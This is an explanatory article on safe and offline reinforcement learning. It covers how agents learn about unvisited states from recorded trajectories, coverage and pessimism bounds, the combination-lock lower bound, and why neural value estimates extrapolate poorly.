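# Learning about unvisited states from offline trajectories in safe reinforcement learning

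## What does it mean to learn about states the agent never visits?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from experience which actions will earn it the most reward over time. In the standard setting, it learns by trial and error. This works well in games and simulators, where a bad action does no harm, but much less well where actions affect patients, students or expensive machines. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) notes that the danger is greatest early on, when the algorithm is still experimenting and knows little about its environment.

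Safe reinforcement learning studies agents that must respect limits on harm, often while they are still learning. Such an agent tends to stay in a small, familiar part of its environment. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent that visits only a limited part of its environment has limited knowledge, and so makes worse decisions than it could. States just outside the familiar part may offer a better way of doing the task, but they may also lead to serious harm. The agent therefore needs a way to learn about these states without visiting them first.

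### States, policies and trajectories

A state describes the agent's situation at one moment in enough detail that what happens next depends only on that state and the action the agent takes. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, usually with some randomness, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions that assigns a probability to each action in each state. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards produced by following a policy. The policy that produced the recordings is the behaviour policy, or logging policy. The policy that someone wants to evaluate or optimise is the target policy, which may visit quite different states.

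The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a reward function R(s, a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a distribution over starting states. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less: a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its face value, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% of an immediate one. The expected discounted return of a policy is then

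J(π) = E_π[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ],

where E_π means the average over the trajectories that π produces. The value function V^π(s) is the same quantity for trajectories that start in state s, and Q^π(s, a) is the quantity for trajectories that start in s with action a and follow π afterwards. The Bellman equation links the value of each state to the values of its successors:

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′) ].

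A wrong guess about an unfamiliar state also affects the estimated value of every state that leads to it.

The last concept is the visit distribution, which records where a policy spends its time, with later steps counting for less:

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr_π(s_t = s, a_t = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the values of d^π add up to one. The return is the sum of the rewards at each state and action, weighted by visits: J(π) = Σ d^π(s, a) R(s, a) / (1 − γ). A state that a policy never enters therefore contributes nothing to that policy's return, and an agent could evaluate its current policy perfectly without knowing anything about such states. That knowledge starts to matter when the agent considers whether another policy would be better.

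### A robot in a corridor

A robot is in a corridor 10 metres long. Its state is its position s, and at each step it can move one metre or stay where it is. The floor gets weaker along the corridor, and the safety margin at position s is 7 − s, but the robot does not know this formula. The margin is 3 at position 4 and 0 at position 7. Positions up to 7 are safe, and beyond that the margin is negative and the floor cracks.

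Suppose also that the robot's reward at each step equals its position, because the useful work lies further in, and that the reward includes no penalty for damaging the floor. Its current policy walks to position 2 and stays there. Recorded trajectories from an earlier controller go as far as position 4 and stop. With γ = 0.9, four possible policies compare as follows.

| The robot walks to, and stays at | Discounted return | Share of discounted visits beyond position 4 | Floor holds? |
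|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (present policy) | 17.1 | 0% | yes |
| 4 (limit of the recordings) | 31.0 | 0% | yes |
| 7 (best safe policy) | 47.0 | 59% | yes |
| 8 | 51.3 | 59% | no |

The robot can learn from the recordings that position 4 is better than position 2, but it can't use them to distinguish the policy that stops at 7 from the one that stops at 8.

### Unvisited states with data and without

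An unvisited state here is one that the agent's current policy does not reach. For the robot, these are all the positions beyond 2, which fall into two groups that need different treatment.

Positions 3 and 4 are in the data because the earlier controller went there, although the robot does not go there now. The controller's trajectories record what reward it earned, how well the floor held and where each action led. We can learn about these positions with ordinary statistics, and more recordings improve the estimates.

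The data include no visits to positions 5 to 10, and more recordings of the same kind would not help. A second corridor could match the first up to position 4 but have a floor that gives way at 5. The earlier controller would have produced the same recordings in both corridors, however many it made, so no method that uses only the recordings can determine which corridor the robot is in. Any conclusion about position 5 needs a further assumption, such as a limit on how much the floor's strength changes per metre, and that assumption may be false.

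The same point applies generally in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy from a fixed set of trajectories with no further interaction. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, explains that a fixed dataset limits how good a policy any algorithm can learn from it, but that some generalisation is necessary because no dataset will contain every state and action. Many theoretical results therefore make assumptions about how well the data cover the relevant states and actions, and about whether the chosen class of functions can represent what the agent needs to learn. Jiang and Xie measure coverage by the ratio of the target policy's visit distribution to that of the data. For the policy that walks to 7, this ratio is infinite at position 5, which the policy visits but the data do not include. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive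 Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, describe what is arguably the weakest condition for learning the best achievable value accurately: the data must cover the states and actions of at least one optimal policy, which the corridor recordings do not.

In practice the border between the two groups is less sharp. A real robot measures its position as 3.97 or 4.02 and may never get the same reading twice, so someone has to decide how close a state must be to a visited one to count as known. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, used a distance threshold θ. A state is known if it lies within θ of some state in the agent's memory, and unknown otherwise. With θ set to half a metre, the corridor is known up to 4.5. This assumes that half a metre makes no important difference.

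García and Fernández also distinguished error states, where an episode ends in damage or injury, from non-error states. Their method assumes that every error state is unknown. Many unknown states are harmless, but their risk function assigns the maximum risk to all of them. In the corridor, this rule would protect the robot from the weak floor beyond 7. It would also treat the stretch from 4.5 to 7 as equally dangerous, although everything the robot could still gain without breaking the floor lies there.

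An agent cannot ignore states outside its data, because a small mistake can carry it there even if it does not head for them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyses a policy that imitates recorded behaviour. If the policy has some chance of leaving the states in its data at each of H steps, and keeps making mistakes once outside, its total error can grow with H², so doubling the length of the task can lead to about four times the error.

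### Passive and active exploration

Here, passive exploration means gaining information about unvisited states without choosing to go there. Active exploration means choosing actions to gain information, with each choice depending on what the agent has learned so far. *Active Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) similarly describes active exploration as querying an unknown environment to predict its behaviour.

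The literature uses several related terms. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses "passive data collection" for cases where the logging policy is fixed before any data are collected. Its examples include healthcare and autonomous driving, where stakeholders may want to approve the policy beforehand. In the worst case, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially, while active collection would need far fewer. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) uses "passive learning" for an agent that trains only on another agent's data. In its basic experiment, two agents received the same data in the same order, but only one of them chose the actions.

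As that experiment shows, one agent may produce a trajectory through active exploration, and another may later learn from it passively. "Passive" describes the learner's relation to its data and implies little about how boldly the data were collected. A cautious agent may therefore learn a lot from recordings of a bold behaviour policy.

"Passive" reinforcement learning also has an older meaning. *Dyna-T* (2022), for example, uses the term for estimating the value of each state under a fixed policy by running that policy in the environment. Such an agent visits the states it learns about, so it is not exploring passively in the sense used here.

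An agent that cannot or should not go and look has broadly four sources of information about unvisited states:

- Other policies' trajectories give direct evidence about any state that some earlier controller, human operator or other agent has entered.
- Regularity assumptions carry evidence from recorded states to similar ones nearby, often through a Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which a quantity may change per unit of distance; Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, assume known constants of this kind for dynamics, reward and cost.
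- A learned model of the environment can generate imagined experience, as in *Exploiting Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Unseen State Augmentations* (2023), which uses one to produce states far from those in the dataset.
- An adviser, such as a human teacher or a trusted controller, can supply a demonstration or an action where the agent has no experience of its own.

Only trajectories from other policies provide observations of an unvisited state without further assumptions. Outside its training data, a learned model extrapolates rather than supplying separate evidence, and its predictions there are only as good as the regularities built into it. An adviser must also have learned about the state somehow, and the agent has to trust that knowledge.

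### Two meanings of "safe"

Researchers use the word "safe" for two different guarantees. One is that the agent keeps within a limit on harm, and the other is that a new policy does no worse than the old one. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) contrasts most work on safe exploration, which tries to avoid catastrophic states and actions, with its own notion of safety, which applies to whole policies and requires them to perform at least as well as a baseline.

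The second guarantee goes by the name of safe policy improvement. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, state it in a form that, in the notation above, reads

Pr( J(π_new) ≥ J(π_old) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ζ is the loss the user will tolerate, and δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. The probability is over the random sampling of the data. Despite the name, the new policy may be slightly worse, because the guarantee allows a loss of up to ζ.

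Neither guarantee implies the other. A robot that never leaves position 0 doesn't damage the floor, but it earns nothing, which is worse than the present policy. A robot that walks to 8 earns three times as much as the present policy but cracks the floor. Galesloot and colleagues make a related criticism of a well-known method for safe policy improvement that falls back on the old policy wherever data are scarce. They point out that the method assumes the old policy is safe and doesn't bound how safe the new one is. One could try to combine the two meanings by subtracting damage from the reward, but someone must then decide how much useful work would justify a cracked floor.

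### Limits on average and limits at every step

The usual way to write down a limit on harm is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost function c(s, a) to the ordinary model and keeps cost separate from reward. Write J_r(π) for the expected discounted reward of a policy and J_c(π) for its expected discounted cost. The problem is then

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where d is the safety budget. (The plain letter d always means this budget, and d^π the visit distribution.) In the corridor, the cost could be 1 for every step spent beyond position 7 and 0 elsewhere.

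This constraint limits only the average cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still occasionally cause a serious accident. Suppose the robot walks to 7 in 99 runs out of 100, and in the remaining run walks to 8 and stays there. The bad run has a discounted cost of about 4.3, so the expected cost is about 0.043. A budget of d = 0.05 allows this policy, even though the robot will eventually break the floor if the runs continue.

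The stricter alternative requires c(s_t, a_t) ≤ w at every step t, with probability one. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) argue in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many real limits have this form. A car must not collide with anything now, however well it has driven so far. A robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface, because a single mistake is irreversible. The two kinds of limit are equivalent when costs are never negative and the budget is zero, since the average cost can then be zero only if every cost is zero. They are not equivalent when the budget is positive.

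There are several options in between. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations. One limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state during an episode. This is hard to optimise directly, so some researchers instead limit the expected number of unsafe steps, which can never be smaller than that probability. If the robot takes an average of at most 0.01 steps per episode beyond position 7, it has at most a 1% chance of going there at all. The survey also shows how to turn a limit on the total cost of each run into a limit at every step. The agent tracks how much of the total limit remains, and the cost of the next step may not exceed that amount. Requiring safety with certainty, the survey notes, usually lowers the reward an agent can earn.

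"Safe with high probability" can apply to one step or to a whole run. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) requires it to apply to the whole run. The difference matters because if each step is safe with probability 99.9% and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one dangerous action in 1,000 steps is about 63%, and it approaches 100% as the run gets longer.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) gives counterexamples to the idea that an agent can be kept safe by letting it move freely among a list of safe states. In one, a safe policy and an unsafe policy include the same state and action but differ in how often the agent goes there. In another, the agent can enter a state that certainly has a return route, but two routes are equally likely to be the right one and the agent cannot tell which. Entering that state is intuitively unsafe even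 though nothing bad happens in it. Similarly, the corridor robot would need to know both that the floor holds at position 6 and that it can get back to position 4.

A safety requirement must also specify when it applies. Zhao and colleagues separate methods that reach safe behaviour only once learning has finished from methods that keep every intermediate policy safe. Offline learning avoids the problem during training, as Wachi and colleagues point out, because the agent does not interact with the real environment. The risk arises when the finished policy is deployed and may enter states that were absent from its data. Wendl and colleagues set the stricter requirement for an agent that continues to learn after deployment. Its policy may receive less reward than the best one for a while, but its expected cost must stay within the budget in every episode, including the first.

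## How much can passively collected trajectories reveal?

How much an agent can learn from other policies' trajectories depends on how well those trajectories cover the states a better policy would visit and the actions it would take.

### Measuring coverage

Let μ(s, a) be the share of recorded steps in which the behaviour policy took action a in state s. The coverage coefficient of a target policy π, which many papers call the concentrability coefficient, is

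C_π = max over all s, a of d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a).

If C_π is 1, the data match the target policy's visits exactly. In the corridor, a policy that walks to position 4 and stays there spends about 66% of its discounted time at that position. If only 1% of the recorded steps show the robot staying at 4, the ratio there is about 66. In the analysis by Jiang and Xie, the error in the estimated return of π is proportional to √(C_π/n), where n is the number of recorded steps. For the same error, a coefficient of 66 therefore requires about 66 times as much data as a coefficient of 1.

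This ratio compares individual states and actions, which is far less demanding than comparing whole trajectories. Importance sampling, an older method, weights each recorded trajectory by how much more likely the target policy was to produce it than the behaviour policy was. In Jiang and Xie's example, an environment has one state and two actions, the behaviour policy acts at random, and the target policy always takes the same action. Only one ten-step trajectory in 1,024 matches the target policy throughout, and importance sampling gives all the others a weight of zero. But C_π is only 2, because half of all recorded steps show the target policy's action. A method that uses states can combine pieces of different trajectories, so the data may support a policy even if nobody has ever followed it from start to finish.

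### Why pessimism needs only one well-covered policy

The simplest way to choose a policy is to estimate every candidate's return and pick the candidate with the highest estimate. This requires data that cover every candidate well, which may be impossible. Jiang and Xie describe a tree-shaped environment in which each sequence of actions leads to a different end state. With 4 actions and 10 steps there are 1,048,576 paths, so whatever the data, at least one path has a coverage coefficient of 1,048,576 or more.

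Poor coverage of a bad policy matters because its estimated value may be too high by chance. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) illustrates this with a bandit, a problem with a single decision. Suppose one action succeeded in 70% of 1,000 trials, and another succeeded in both of its two trials. The second has the higher average, but two trials are weak evidence. An algorithm that picks the highest average tends to pick lucky estimates like this one.

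The remedy is to subtract a penalty that reflects the uncertainty. With a penalty of 1.36/√n, which bounds the error of each average with 95% confidence, the first action scores about 0.66 and the second 0.04. Pessimistic value iteration, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, applies this idea to tasks with H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. It works backwards from the end:

1. Set the value of every state after the last step to zero.
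2. For the current step h, use the data to estimate the reward of each action plus the value of the state that follows.
3. Subtract a penalty Γ_h(s, a). The penalties must be large enough that, with high probability, none of the estimates is wrong by more than its penalty.
4. Clip the result to lie between 0 and H − h + 1, the most reward that the remaining steps can bring.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest score, record that score as the state's value, and move back one step.

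If the penalties are valid, the final policy π_new satisfies

J(π_opt) − J(π_new) ≤ 2 Σ_h E_{π_opt}[ Γ_h(s_h, a_h) ],

where J is the expected total reward over the H steps and π_opt is the best policy. The average on the right runs only over states and actions that the best policy visits, so uncertainty elsewhere does not affect the bound. The bandit shows why. The chosen action has the highest pessimistic score, and its true value is at least that score. Its true value is therefore at least the pessimistic score of the best action, and the loss cannot exceed the amount by which that score underestimates the best action.

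For environments with a finite number S of states, *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives an error of order √(H³ S C_opt / n), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of recorded episodes and C_opt is the best policy's coefficient, computed separately for each step.

A pessimistic algorithm still can't learn about what the data leave out. If a state and action never appear together in the data, the penalty must be about as large as all the reward that might follow. In the corridor, the algorithm would send the robot to position 4, where the recordings stop, and rule out both the sound floor at 5 and the weak floor at 8 because it has no data on either. Jiang and Xie point out that a pessimistic guarantee can still be useful in such a case, since it allows comparison with any policy the data cover well, not just the best one.

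### The combination lock

All this takes the data as given. Xiao and colleagues asked how good the data can be when the experimenter chooses the logging policy but must do so before learning anything about the environment. Let S and A be the numbers of states and actions. To find a policy within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ, any algorithm needs a number of episodes of at least the order of

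A^min(S−1, H) · ln(1/δ) / ε²

in the worst case, even with the best choice of logging policy.

The proof uses an environment that works like a combination lock. With 4 actions and 10 steps, it has ten states in a row and one trap state. In each of the ten states, one right action moves the agent along the row, and the other three send it to the trap, where it stays without reward until the episode ends. The only reward comes from taking the right action in the tenth state. This reward is noisy, with an average of either +2ε or −2ε.

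The experimenter fixes the logging policy first, so the proof can use a lock whose correct action in each state is the one this policy chooses least often. The policy chooses that action with probability at most 1/4, so it opens the lock in at most one of every 4^10 episodes on average. A policy that chooses all actions equally often achieves this maximum rate, which is one opening per 1,048,576 episodes. A million episodes recorded under that policy would still have about a 39% chance of containing no opening.

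Episodes that end in the trap look the same whichever reward lies behind the lock. Yet the agent has to open the lock if the average reward is +2ε and leave it shut if it is −2ε. One opening doesn't settle the matter either, because the reward is noisy. With noise of standard deviation 1, every algorithm fails on at least one of the two locks if the number of episodes is no more than

A^H · ln(1/(4δ)) / (8ε²).

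For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 21 million.

Pessimism cannot avoid this problem. The policy that opens the lock has a per-step coverage coefficient of 1,048,576 under uniform logging, and the error bound for pessimistic value iteration grows with that coefficient. Xiao and colleagues also proved upper bounds for a pessimistic algorithm and for one that uses its estimates without adjustment. Both bounds are close to the lower bound, and they do not expect pessimism to help much in the worst case.

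### Why a nearly optimal logging policy may not help

Xiao and colleagues show that starting from a logging policy that already performs well does not help in the worst case. The best policy in the lock earns only 2ε, so a policy that almost never gets through, and earns almost nothing, is already within 2ε of optimal. Halving that gap still takes exponentially many episodes. A policy can be close to the best in return and still visit none of the states whose data are needed to improve it. This matters for a safe agent, whose cautious behaviour may earn nearly as much as the best policy.

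Favouring some actions doesn't help in the worst case either. Suppose the logging policy chooses one action 10% of the time in every state and the other three 30% each. If the rare action is always the right one, the lock opens on average once in ten billion episodes. The uniform policy is the best choice for someone who knows nothing about the environment, because it doesn't choose any action less often than the others.

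The number of samples grows exponentially because the policy has to act correctly many times in a row to reach an informative state. A bandit has no sequence of states to pass through, so passive and active collection are similarly effective. The exponential growth also disappears if the experimenter can sample any state and action directly, as some simulators allow. The lock has 44 state-action pairs, so sampling them uniformly tests the crucial one every 44 samples on average. This is still passive, because the experimenter fixes the probabilities in advance. In general, the number of samples needed is proportional to S times A, with further factors for the horizon and the accuracy. But Xiao and colleagues find it hard to imagine a realistic use outside a simulator, because real data come from following some policy.

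An active agent needs far fewer episodes because it can remember which actions worked. At each of the first nine states it makes at most three mistakes before it knows the right action, so it reaches the tenth state after at most 27 failed episodes. It can then return there as often as it needs to measure the noisy reward. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives the general rate for active learning as S A H³/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. If the lock grows from 10 steps to 20, this rate rises about 15-fold, while the passive bound rises about a million-fold.

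### When the bound applies

The theorem describes the worst environment for a given logging policy, and most environments are not locks. In the corridor, a wrong move delays the robot only a little. A robot that chooses at random between moving forward, moving back and staying put would first reach position 7 after 84 steps on average, but it would also step onto position 8 and crack the floor after an average of 108 steps. The theorem covers only the number of episodes, not the damage done in them, so the logging policy that is best in the worst case may be one that nobody could safely run.

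The assumption that the experimenter knows nothing is also a strong one. Doctors, drivers and engineers know much about which actions to take before they record anything. If a logging policy takes the right action 90% of the time at each step, it opens the ten-step lock in about 35% of episodes, and the coefficient of the best policy falls from about a million to about 3. Xiao and colleagues noted in 2021 that the promising results on offline benchmarks almost always came from data collected by a noisy version of a nearly optimal policy, a way of collecting data they considered unrealistic. Success on such benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how an algorithm would do with data from someone who did not already know roughly what to do.

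The exponent is the smaller of S − 1 and H, so with 4 actions and 3 steps the exponential factor is at most 64, however many states there are. Discounting also limits the exponent. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it stops growing at 16 because rewards much further ahead no longer matter at that accuracy. But if the goal is the long-run average reward, no finite number of episodes is enough in the worst case, because the best policy may depend on a state that the logging policy almost never reaches.

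Even with a short horizon, the number of states matters. The upper bound that Xiao and colleagues prove for uniform logging includes a factor of S³, where S is the number of states, so the bound is useless when the state is a camera image. Problems with many states need some assumption that connects different states. That assumption can be smoothness, but much of the theory instead assumes that values depend on a limited number of known features.

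### What function approximation adds

Function approximation means choosing value estimates from a restricted class of functions, such as weighted sums of features. The strongest positive results concern linear Markov decision processes, in which both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in known features. For this case Jin and colleagues use the penalty

Γ(s, a) = β √( φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a) ),

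where φ(s, a) is the list of features, Λ summarises the features in the data, and β sets the level of confidence. The penalty is small wherever the recorded features point in the relevant directions, even if the data never include the state itself. They prove that no method can do substantially better, apart from factors that depend on the horizon and the number of features.

In the corridor example, suppose the robot assumes that the safety margin changes linearly with position, and that it has the same number of readings at each position from 0 to 4. The penalty at position 7 is then only about twice the penalty at position 4 (leaving out a small stabilising term in Λ), so the robot could estimate where the floor becomes unsafe without going there. In the second corridor described earlier, where the floor gives way at 5, the same calculation would give a wrong estimate despite the low penalty.

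Under weaker assumptions, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the horizon. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (2020) proves this even when the class contains the true value function, a condition known as realizability, and the data cover every feature direction. The standard method fits the last step by least squares and works backwards, using each estimate as the target for the step before, and its variance can grow exponentially as it does so. According to *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a later result by Andrea Zanette is stronger because it holds for any data distribution the experimenter chooses.

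*Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021) proves that, in large state spaces, a bounded coverage coefficient does not solve the problem either, even with realizability and tasks of only three steps. The difficulty comes from the number of states rather than the length of the task.

These results led many theorists to assume Bellman completeness, which requires that computing one step of reward plus the next state's value from any function in the class gives another function in the class. Linear Markov decision processes satisfy this condition. It is awkward to rely on because adding functions to the class can break it, as Jiang and Xie point out, so replacing a model that seems too simple with a richer one isn't necessarily safer.

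*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q∗-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves that even completeness may not be enough when the data cover only the best policy. In its example, the agent first chooses between two actions, which lead through two large groups of states to two different endings. Both endings offer the same best reward, but the data show which action earns it at only one of them. The agent should head for that ending, but it cannot determine which first action leads there. The value functions don't help because they assign the same value to both groups.

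The agent could still try to identify the better first action in two ways. It could compare immediate rewards, since the better action earns slightly more, but detecting a difference of Δ takes about 1/Δ² samples. It could also trace the recorded transitions through the groups, but if the groups are large, it rarely sees the same intermediate state twice. The problem remains even when the data contain complete trajectories. In a version of the result for such data, the number of trajectories needed grows with the smallest of 2^H, √S and 1/Δ². An agent may therefore estimate the best achievable value almost exactly and still be unable to determine which policy is safe to deploy.

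Jiang and Xie's positive result for one well-covered policy avoids this problem by additionally assuming that the function class can represent the value of every candidate policy and is complete for the comparison policy. Liu and colleagues instead split the loss into the error in the estimated values and the difficulty of choosing a policy given the remaining uncertainty. The choice is easier when there is a clear gap between the best action and the next best, or a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. With such a penalty and suitable conditions on the value estimates, their bound on the number of samples grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ for the previous bound.

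### Structure can make good data possible without providing them

Some environments have a simple underlying structure that limits how much data is needed to cover them fully. *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability* (Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy, 2024) studies coverability, the smallest coefficient that a single data distribution, designed with knowledge of the environment, can achieve for all policies at once. When a few underlying states generate many different observations, coverability is at most the number of underlying states times the number of actions. In low-rank environments, where a limited number of factors describes all transitions, it is at most the number of factors times the number of actions.

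The combination lock is easy by this measure, with a coverability of at most 44. A suitable mixture of policies could collect a good dataset for it, but finding that mixture requires knowing the combination or learning it along the way. Amortila and colleagues therefore use their measure to guide active exploration. Steier similarly distinguishes coverage that an agent builds for itself, as in exploration before anyone has specified a reward, from coverage that it inherits from a behaviour policy and cannot improve.

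### Hidden states bring back the exponential cost

Combining pieces of different trajectories works only if the learner can tell when two trajectories pass through the same state, and often it can't because it sees only partial observations. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) studies this case with a logging policy that has a small memory. Each step has at most two hidden states, the logging policy gives each of three actions a probability of at least 1/6, and several standard coverage constants for such problems stay below 10 regardless of the task's length. Even so, the number of trajectories needed to tell a policy with value 1/4 from one with value 3/4 grows by 50% with each additional step. For a 30-step task and 95% confidence, the bound is about 1.2 million trajectories.

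*Revealing After Overwriting* (2026) finds that the exact growth rate for a related family of problems with four actions is 4^(H−1)/ε². A form of importance sampling achieves this rate. It discards nearly all the data, which is wasteful when the learner can see the state, but for these problems no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

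## Why do neural networks misjudge states missing from their data?

A neural network returns a value for every state and action, including those unlike anything in its training data, where the value may be badly wrong. A lookup table would have a visible gap there instead. Extrapolation error is the error of a learned value at states or actions that the data lack or rarely contain. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, traced it to several causes. The data may contain nothing similar, or too few outcomes of a random transition. Training also gives most weight to what the behaviour policy did often, which may not be what the new policy will do.

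### How one wrong value spreads

Q-learning, the basis of many offline methods, adjusts the network's estimate Q(s, a) towards a target that it computes from each recorded step:

target = r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′).

Bootstrapping means that the target includes one of the network's own estimates. The next state s′ comes from the recordings, but the maximum is taken over all actions, including those nobody tried in s′. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out that training therefore uses values of unseen actions but never values of unseen states. Unseen states become a problem once the trained policy acts. In the corridor, a network that overvalues the untried step forward from position 4 would send the robot to position 5, for which there is no data.

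Suppose the best action in some state is worth 10, but the network values an untried action there at 15. With γ = 0.9 and no reward in between, the state before it gets a value of 13.5 instead of 9, and the one before that gets 12.15 instead of 8.1. Ten steps back, the estimate is still about 1.7 too high. The data may cover these earlier states well, but more recordings of them would not correct the error, because training would pull their values towards the same wrong target.

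As in the earlier bandit example, picking the highest estimate tends to select an overestimate, so the network's errors do not cancel out. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 10, and the network's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 14.6.

An agent that can act corrects such mistakes by trying the overvalued action and seeing what happens. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimation can even help such an agent by leading it to explore. An offline agent can't try the action, so it never gets the correction. A safe agent may be unable to try it either, if discovering that position 8 is overvalued would mean cracking the floor.

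### Two agents, one stream of data

Fujimoto and colleagues trained two agents on a simulated one-legged robot, using the same algorithm and the same data, but only one agent controlled the robot. The other did much worse in every trial. In another test, an agent trained on a million steps from an expert soon began to prefer actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged.

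Ostrovski and colleagues developed the two-agent test into a method they call tandem learning. They took the idea from a 1963 psychology experiment in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled their movement developed adequate vision.

In the tandem version, the active agent learned by playing a video game, and the passive agent trained on the same data in the same order. They shared a network design and learning rule, and differed only in their random starting weights. Each run lasted 200 million steps, and each agent was tested separately at regular intervals.

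Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that were good enough for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. Their value estimates tended to agree for actions the active agent usually took, but less so for other actions. In about 12 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and these overestimates grew during training.

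A likely explanation for this result is that the active agent's data contain corrections of its own mistakes but not of the different mistakes the passive agent makes. The exponential lower bound for passive data does not explain the result, because in the combination lock the recordings almost never reach the crucial state, whereas here one agent learned well from the same recordings.

Ostrovski and colleagues then also removed the difference in starting weights. They trained one agent, copied it, and froze one copy, which went on playing without learning. The other copy, the passive agent, continued to train on the frozen copy's data. It started with a good policy and received data from exactly that policy, yet offline training quickly lowered its scores in all but the easiest games.

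### Bootstrapping, data or the network?

To test the role of bootstrapping, the researchers trained the passive agent on the active agent's targets instead of its own. The passive network no longer overestimated values relative to the active one, but the gap in scores shrank only a little. In another test, they removed bootstrapping and trained a copied agent to predict the actual returns that followed each recorded action. Its predictions for the recorded behaviour became accurate, but its scores still collapsed. They concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but is not its main cause.

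The data had a larger effect. When the active agent took more random actions, the passive agent's score came closer to the active agent's. Having the game randomly repeat the previous action made no substantial difference, presumably because it added no new actions to the data. Giving the passive agent a larger store of past data mostly delayed its decline. More training on the same data made the passive agent worse, so its poor performance was not due to too little training.

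The evidence about the network is less direct. On small control tasks, the performance gap between the agents was smaller with wider networks and larger with deeper ones. On Atari, the two agents shared the first four of five layers, which only the active agent trained. The passive agent, which trained only the last layer, then performed about as well as the active one. This suggests that the problem arises because a deep network can generalise in many different ways where the data are sparse.

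Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the main cause is narrow data combined with a network that extrapolates too freely. They conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution unless something else restrains the network. The agent's own experience seems to provide that restraint. When 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. In a dangerous environment, however, someone would have to make sure the agent's actions were safe.

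### Later tests of the tandem effect

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, repeated the experiment with agents that learn a model of the environment and train their policies on imagined experience. Across 31 tasks in robotics and simple games, the passive agents commonly fell behind, even though the laws of motion are the same whoever collects the data. In some tasks the gap remained large even when the passive agent used an exact copy of the active agent's model throughout, so differences between the models don't fully explain it.

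These agents needed less experience of their own than the Atari players. Adding 10% at regular intervals was enough to restore the active agent's performance. An adaptive version, which collected data only when the model's prediction errors showed that the agent had reached unfamiliar states, needed 5.67% on average. That figure counts only the data added for training, not the test episodes the method has to run in the real environment to detect unfamiliar states.

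The effect did not appear in a simplified version of Space Invaders, where the passive agent could already do the task and even learned faster than the active one. Better demonstrations did not solve the problem. Agents trained only on the second half of the recordings, when the active agent was already skilled, did worse than those trained on all of them, because skilled behaviour covers fewer states.

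*NFQ2.0* (2025) gives a partial counterexample, in which offline learning succeeded at balancing a pole on a cart when the data were plentiful and included successful trajectories. The harder problem was deciding, without testing, which policy was best and when to stop training. These decisions matter more if further training can ruin a good policy, as it did in the Atari experiments.

### Three ways to stay close to the data

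*SMAC* (2026) sorts most offline methods into three groups. The first keeps the policy's actions close to the recorded ones, the second pessimistically lowers the values of unrecorded actions, and the third keeps unrecorded actions out of the training target.

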